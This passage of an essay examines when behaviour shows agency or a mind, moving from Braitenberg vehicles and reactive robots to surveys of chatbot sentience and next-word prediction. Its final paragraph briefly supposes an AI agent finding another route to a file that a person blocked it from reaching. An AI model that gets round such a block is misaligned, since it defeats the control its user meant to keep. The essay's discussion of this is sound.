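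Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

### A barrier in front of the lamp

On an open floor, a goal-seeker, which can work out a route, and a reflex machine like 2b are equally likely to reach the lamp. An observer who starts out thinking a vehicle is equally likely to be either one will therefore still think so after watching it reach the lamp a hundred times.

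She then puts up a barrier low enough for the lamp to shine over it. Suppose a goal-seeker would fail to go round it with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because it did not notice the gap at the end, and a reflex machine with a probability of 0.9. If the vehicle fails once, the odds are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, that it is a reflex machine. A second, independent failure multiplies the odds by 9, to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If the vehicle had gone round the barrier at the first attempt, the odds would have been 9 to 1 that it was a goal-seeker.

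The trials should be independent. If the observer puts the vehicle back in the same place in front of the same barrier, a goal-seeker that missed the gap the first time will probably miss it again, so she learns little from a second failure. She should move the barrier or use a different kind.

The calculation also covers only two kinds of vehicle. The Swarthmore robots had 2b's wiring but could back away when they got stuck, and such a robot might get round a short barrier without any idea of a route. If it failed only 10% of the time, a successful detour would be equally strong evidence for either it or the goal-seeker. To distinguish them, she would need a barrier that a robot can't get round by backing away, such as a deep U-shaped one with the lamp beyond the closed end. Somebody could then add a rule for U-shaped barriers. Each new rule lengthens the description of the mechanism, while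 "it wants the light" stays the same length, so mentioning the goal becomes more worthwhile as the vehicle gets past more barriers.

### Swapping the motors

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change its shape for a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. They think Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it relies only on what a system actually does. They also point out that compression does not help when the behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice, which is already as short as it can be.

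Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

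An experimenter can change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left then gives it the 0.7 chance. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to learn about the ice, it was choosing right because of where that took it. If it keeps choosing right, it may just have a habit of turning right.

One can do the same to vehicle 2b by swapping the cables to its motors, so that the signal meant for the right wheel drives the left one. This uncrosses its wires and turns it into 2a, the coward. It will turn away from the lamp every time and never correct this, however long it runs. The same swap turns vehicle 3a into the explorer, which doesn't correct the change either, so neither vehicle is an agent by this definition.

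Braitenberg's learning vehicles have a stronger claim to agency, because whether one comes to avoid lamps depends on what happens when it approaches them. Such a vehicle might still be unable to adapt if somebody swapped its motors, so a system can be an agent with respect to some changes and not others.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are one. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. By the same reasoning, vehicle 2b, which steers into lamps, forms an agent together with Braitenberg, its designer.

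This explains rather well where a simple machine's apparent purpose comes from. Bennett, however, held that an animal's wants depend on how it behaves, and would behave, in different surroundings, not on how it came to exist. If a designer built one vehicle and an accident in a scrapyard produced an identical one, it would be odd to say that only the first wanted anything. If we include the creation process, we learn who had the goal, which for 2b was Braitenberg.

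### Does the choice of boundary decide it?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) addresses where to draw the boundary of a system. It uses a definition under which an agent must, among other things, be separate from its surroundings and steer by its own goals. It argues that nobody can say whether a thermostat meets such conditions without first choosing a frame of reference, and that other definitions would not remove the problem. That may be right, but some answers can still be better than others, because once an observer has decided that "the vehicle" means the thing on wheels, what it does after she swaps its motors is a matter of fact.

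*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) combines the two approaches, attributing agency to a system to the extent that it is useful to describe it in mental terms and that it adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. Vehicle 2b barely meets the first requirement and fails the second.

Other recent work disagrees about how much a successful description proves. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should treat the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that it is an agent, not merely that we can talk as if it were. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which considers only outward behaviour, treats the stance as optional and notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats a mathematical definition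 of goals and beliefs as still to be found. It describes two rival starting points, which treat an agent either as maximising the value it expects from its actions or as actively predicting its own future.

### What the tests leave out

A vehicle that passed every test with barriers and motors might still want something other than the light, such as warmth, the lamp itself, or equal readings on its two sensors. In an ordinary room, all of these goals would take it to the same place. An experimenter could separate some of them with a cold lamp or a mirror, but she would need a new experiment for each alternative she thought of.

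Failure to go round the barrier can also mislead an observer, because a person may want to reach the other side but be unable to move or have a reason to hide what he wants.

Above all, the tests leave out feeling. A thirsty person finds ways round obstacles to water, but thirst is also unpleasant, and drinking is a relief. The barrier calculation does not include such feelings. It would give the same probabilities for a vehicle that longed for the lamp and one that felt nothing, so we could not tell them apart however many detours we observed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

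McCarthy thought it best to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and refused to argue with anyone who said that a machine had none unless it also did some further thing. On his approach, a machine could have goals without feelings, and "it wants the light" could be true of a vehicle that used many different means to reach lamps. Someone who thinks wanting requires feeling would still call that sentence false, even if they agreed with McCarthy about all of the vehicle's wiring and everything it will do next.

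## What AI researchers concluded, and whether it holds for language models

In the 1980s, some AI researchers began building robots that worked rather like Braitenberg's vehicles. They wanted to know how much machinery a robot needs for its behaviour to look intelligent, and several concluded that it needs much less than their colleagues thought.

### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was reacting against robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, which sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, and used the model to plan before it moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he recalls that Shakey and two later robots like it were extremely slow, despite having the most powerful computers available and surroundings that hardly changed. They spent much of their computing time on perception and building the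 model. One of them, the CART, failed because the shadows moved with the sun, which disrupted its estimates of its own position.

Brooks built robots without a central model or planner. They had several simple control circuits that ran at the same time, each connecting certain sensor signals to a certain kind of movement. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) illustrates the design with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and lives among slow predators. One circuit makes it feed when it senses sugar, another makes it run from predators, and a third, which overrides the others, stops it when something looms in front of it. The designer set these priorities in advance, and no part of the insect compares goals or predicts the results of its actions. Someone watching it wander, feed and flee would still think it was choosing between goals.

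Brooks wrote that such robots "are observed to be intelligent", but that their intelligence comes from their situation, the way their sensors transform signals, and the physical contact between their bodies and the world, as well as from the computer inside them. On this view, "intelligent" is partly an observer's description of the whole scene. Brooks still thought observers could legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals, even if the robot manipulated no symbols representing them.

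It is less clear that Brooks's robots did without representations. Kirsh points out that their wires carried signals that varied with things outside, such as the edges of objects, and that some people would count this as representation. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and differ from it in lacking central control. That seems right, since even vehicle 2b has a wire whose signal tracks the light on one side.

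### The frame-of-reference problem

Rolf Pfeifer, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues turned this point about observers into a warning. Their favourite example was the "Swiss robots" from their own laboratory. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) explain in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* that each robot has two motors and two infrared sensors, one at the front left and one at the front right. If something is close to one sensor, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise it goes straight. Three or four of these robots can tidy an arena full of scattered polystyrene cubes. After about 20 minutes, most of the cubes are in a few clusters, and the rest are along the walls.

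The robots push cubes into clusters because their two sensors are further apart than the length of a cube. When a cube is straight ahead, neither sensor detects it, so the robot pushes it along. When another cube comes near one side, the robot turns away and leaves the first cube next to it. If someone moves one sensor to the middle of the front, the robot turns away from cubes instead of pushing them, and no clusters form, although the program is the same. At a workshop in 1995, Dennett said that the robots were cleaning up, "but that's not what they think they are doing".

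Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, divide what they call the *frame-of-reference problem* into three issues:

1. *Perspective.* An observer's description of a behaviour is not a description of the mechanism that produces it. "Tidying up" describes what people see in the arena, but the robots' circuits register only something on the left or something on the right.
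2. *Behaviour versus mechanism.* Behaviour results from a system and its surroundings together, so the mechanism alone cannot explain it. With cubes wider than the gap between the sensors, the same robots would not make clusters.
3. *Complexity.* The complexity of a behaviour does not show how complex the mechanism is. Simon's ant is their example.

Perspective also matters when people watch one another. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Pfeifer and Scheier's 1999 textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, gives the example of a friend getting up from a cafeteria table to go to class. An observer might divide his behaviour into "avoiding a chair" and "going toward the exit", or into movements of the left and right legs. Neither division shows that he has separate internal modules, such as one for avoiding chairs and another for going toward exits. The chapter cites Braitenberg's vehicles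 as machines that control their behaviour without such modules.

Pfeifer writes in *Symbols, patterns, and behavior* that the complexity of the ant's path is "in the eye of the observer". Pfeifer and Scheier, more carefully, imagine an ant a hundred times larger that follows the same rules on the same beach. It would walk almost straight home, because the pebbles would no longer be obstacles. So the complexity comes from how the ant and the beach fit together, whereas Simon's account suggests that it comes from the beach alone.

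They also point out that moving a hand in a straight line from one point to another looks very simple but takes complicated processing to control the joints. An observer who always guessed that the mechanism was simple would be wrong about the hand. The frame-of-reference problem is therefore a reason not to guess a mechanism from how the behaviour looks, rather than a reason to assume the mechanism is simple.

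### Kirsh's reply to Brooks

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, interpreted Brooks and his fellow robot builders as claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh thought this was true of a surprising amount of activity. For example, someone doing a jigsaw can find the right place for a piece by looking at its corners and trying it out. They don't need to plan ahead, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move.

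However, this works only if the surroundings contain enough cues to guide each action. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity in which they often do not:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for things one cannot yet sense
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving a problem before acting, such as working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs
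- creative activities, including much of the use of language

Making tea for visitors involves both kinds of control. A reactive system might manage the pouring and stirring. But the number of cups depends on how many people are waiting, and the cups have to be arranged to fit on the tray and not fall on the way to the next room.

According to Kirsh, a creature with the concept "red" can recognise that apples and paint can both be red, and can combine "red" with its other concepts, including in thoughts about things that are not the case. This helps it apply what it learns in one situation to another. Suppose a robot finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle. These features don't help it find a coffee cup, so someone has to add another circuit for cups. A robot that represented cans and cups as the same kind of graspable object could use what it had learned about one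 to pick up the other.

Kirsh was right that reactive designs would not simply scale up to his five activities. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do many of these activities in text, including taking advice and adapting a recipe, but their developers did not build them by adding reflexes to an insect-like robot. They also did not write concepts into the models as symbols, which was the main alternative when Kirsh was writing. Kirsh had allowed that a system might combine concepts systematically without containing any parts that an engineer could identify as symbols.

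### Two lessons from the same robots

One lesson of the Swiss robots is to be suspicious of apparent minds. The robots seem to want a tidy arena, but nothing in them represents tidiness, and if one sensor were in the wrong place, they would leave the mess forever without correcting themselves.

The other lesson is to expect a lot from simple mechanisms. The robots tidied the arena even though they had no concept of tidiness, so anyone who inferred from this lack that the cubes would stay scattered would be wrong about the practical result. Doubting that a machine has such a concept is useful when deciding how to describe it, but is a poor guide to what it can do.

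### Do people attribute minds to chatbots?

The lesson about suspicion is the basis of a common argument about language models:

1. People attribute minds to things with trivial mechanisms.
2. People attribute minds to chatbots.
3. So when people attribute minds to chatbots, their judgment is unreliable.

Most of the evidence for the first premise is about movement, but trivial mechanisms can also produce words. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used keywords and simple rules to turn what someone typed into a reply, often a question. Some people confided in it as though it understood them, which dismayed him.

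The second premise is less true than it sounds. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that only about 17% of Americans think some current AIs are sentient, meaning roughly that they can have experiences, which is not measurably different from 18% in 2021. The share who saw AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appeared, but by 2026 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

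Far more people had used a chatbot by then. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults found that about a quarter used them every day and one in ten used them for emotional support.

The 18% in 2021 cannot have based their answers on conversations with ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. They may have been thinking of films, voice assistants or news stories. The machines have changed a great deal since then, but the share of people who call some of them sentient has stayed the same. People's answers may have little to do with how the machines work, or people may have noticed the changes and think, perhaps correctly, that none of them bears on sentience.

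The wording of the question can change the result much more than five years of progress did. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to what extent ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About a third said it definitely was not, and the other two-thirds allowed at least some possibility. This is compatible with the 17%, because a person who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that ChatGPT feels something belongs with the two-thirds, but would probably answer "no" if asked whether any current AI is sentient.

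Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, found an even higher figure, with 68% agreeing that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Anyone who thinks dogs have feelings has good reason to agree, whatever she thinks about robots, so this figure is almost no evidence about whether people attribute feelings to machines.

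In a press release that TrendWatching quotes, Colombatto said the results demonstrate the power of language, because "a conversation alone" can lead people to think that something very unlike them has a mind. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it, but those who already thought it had experiences may have been keener to talk to it. If conversation by itself had a strong and lasting effect, the Sentience Institute's figures would probably have risen as chatbot use grew, and they did not. A better test would randomly assign people to use or avoid a chatbot for some weeks.

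People also may not believe what they say about machines in surveys. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites research on careless answers and on expressive ones, which people give to show an attitude rather than to report a belief. Both could inflate a figure as low as 17%. But someone angry about AI might also deny that it has feelings to show her anger.

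People's concern for AI can also change separately from their beliefs about it. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who said that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% to 64%, and the share who supported welfare standards for them fell from 59% to 51%. Both questions were about sentient AIs, so doubts about whether present systems feel anything should not affect the answers. Respondents may have ignored that condition, or they may have become less sympathetic to AI in general. In the 2026 survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans.

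### What the impression is worth

Even if only a minority of people attribute minds to chatbots, the argument is right that the impression of a mind is weak evidence. Suppose that people would get this impression from 80% of chatbots that had minds, and from 70% of chatbots that did not. Someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular chatbot has a mind, and then learns that it gives people the impression of one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

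(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.71, or about 11%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the impression that a chatbot has a mind is little evidence that it does. Chatbots without minds would give that impression almost as often as chatbots with minds.

However, the calculation gives no reason to go below 10%. Nor does the argument show that chatbots have no minds, or that they must be as simple inside as a Braitenberg vehicle, though people sometimes take it that far. People use much the same habits to attribute minds to one another, and no one concludes from their mistakes about triangles that their friends have no minds. And nobody could have discovered that vehicle 2b had just two wires by studying how people describe it.

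### How a language model differs from vehicle 2b

Heider and Simmel's triangle could only move, whereas a chatbot can write "I was worried about you" and, when asked, explain what it was worried about. In one respect this is much better evidence of agency than movement, because a long conversation rules out many simple mechanisms. Anyone who asked ELIZA about something that happened earlier in their story, for example, could soon tell that it was following simple rules.

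In another respect, words are worse evidence. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people reporting their worries, so a model can produce a convincing report of worry whether or not anything in it resembles worry. By contrast, nobody trained vehicle 2b on examples of aggressive driving. The chatbot is more like Heider's film, since part of what the reader recognises in it came from people. But no particular person planned the chatbot's words to this user the way Heider planned his bully.

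Developers can also change what a chatbot says about itself by rewarding it for describing feelings or for denying that it has any. This would change users' impressions even if nothing else about the system changed, so the chatbot's denials need checking as much as its claims to have feelings.

The biggest difference between a language model and Vehicle 2b is that training sets the model's parameters, whereas a person chose the vehicle's wiring. Interpretability researchers are still working out what those parameters do, so a language model is closer to Vehicle 6, with its unplanned copying mistakes.

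Language models also now often complete long tasks, such as programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model may have to find a fault, try a repair, run a test, see that the repair has failed and try something else. Vehicle 2b, by contrast, would fail if a sheet of glass stood between it and the lamp. Pfeifer and Scheier's warning about complexity has less force here, because the surroundings do not supply the solution as the beach supplies the bends in the ant's path. They do provide some help, since error messages guide the next attempt and the user's instructions may contain part of the answer. Just as Pfeifer and Scheier enlarged the ant, researchers can remove the error messages or make the instructions vaguer to find out how much this help matters.

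Success of this kind is good evidence that a system can keep working towards a result by different means, but it is no evidence that the system enjoys succeeding.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People who think that language models are trivial often say that they only predict the next word. This is a fair description of the first and longest stage of training. The network reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is:

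penalty = −log(probability given to the actual next piece)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right piece a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. The penalty depends only on this probability, so two networks that always give the same probabilities get the same penalty, even if they work differently inside. The training objective therefore does not show which mechanism training has produced.

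Suppose a text contains "482,913 + 307,758 =". The next number should be 790,671. A network could have memorised this sum, but there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and most of them have probably never appeared in any text. A network that gets nearly all of these sums right must therefore have some way of adding. It is still predicting the next word when it adds, so predicting words does not rule out being able to add.

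Likewise, someone who knows only that Vehicle 6's ancestors had to survive does not know how many wires it has. In any case, language models are no longer trained only to predict words. Developers usually then reward a model for giving answers that people prefer, or for solving problems correctly.

None of this shows that a language model has a rich mechanism for any particular task. The same model may add numbers by a general method but answer a riddle by repeating a memorised answer. To find out, researchers have to test it on new riddles or examine its internal computations.

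### Looking inside, and denying too much

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of language models to check the models' statements about themselves. They tested three families of models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters and the largest with 120 billion, and asked each model over 100 questions about whether it or a human was conscious or had experiences. The models consistently answered that humans were conscious and that they themselves were not.

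Kaiser and Enderby then tested whether the models believed their own denials. They used "believe" to mean having a state that affects how a system works, whether or not that state feels like anything. They trained classifiers, programs that sort patterns of activity inside a network, to detect what a model treats as true rather than what it outputs. None of their three methods gave clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

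This counts against the idea that these models secretly think they are sentient, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are. A model could be wrong about itself, and if its developers trained it to deny having feelings, they may have changed what it believes as well as what it says. Kaiser and Enderby hold that the question of whether language models are sentient has no empirical answer. Still, the experiment at least tests the models directly, which a survey of users does not.

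People can also attribute too little to machines. They once thought that playing chess or Go, recognising pictures and translating would require intelligence. As machines mastered each task, critics said that the method was not really intelligent, or that the intelligence belonged to the programmers. This response can be reasonable. Loeb argued that following a light is no evidence of a mind once a simple machine can do it, and a chess program that wins by trying huge numbers of moves gives a similar reason to rethink what chess requires. But Loeb could explain how the electric dog worked. Someone who dismisses a language model's achievement without knowing how the model produced it has no such explanation and is relying only on the fact that a machine did it.

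Kirsh's account of concepts is a useful test for language models because he wrote it long before they existed and used it to say what insect-like robots lacked. A language model can say that apples and paint can both be red, and can work out what might be different if grass were red too. Models that accept pictures can recognise a dog from many angles. By Kirsh's standard, these models seem to have concepts. A critic who replies that they have only learned how people combine words needs to say what a system with the concept would do or contain that these models don't.

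Statements such as "it doesn't really plan" are often unclear in the same way. The speaker may mean that the model has no experience of planning, which is very hard to test, or that it will not do something now to make a later step possible, which is easy to test and may well be false. If she infers the second from the first, she may block only the most obvious route to a file she wants to keep from an AI agent, and never check whether it has found another. She could also believe that the agent is fond of her, and so attribute both too much and too little to it.
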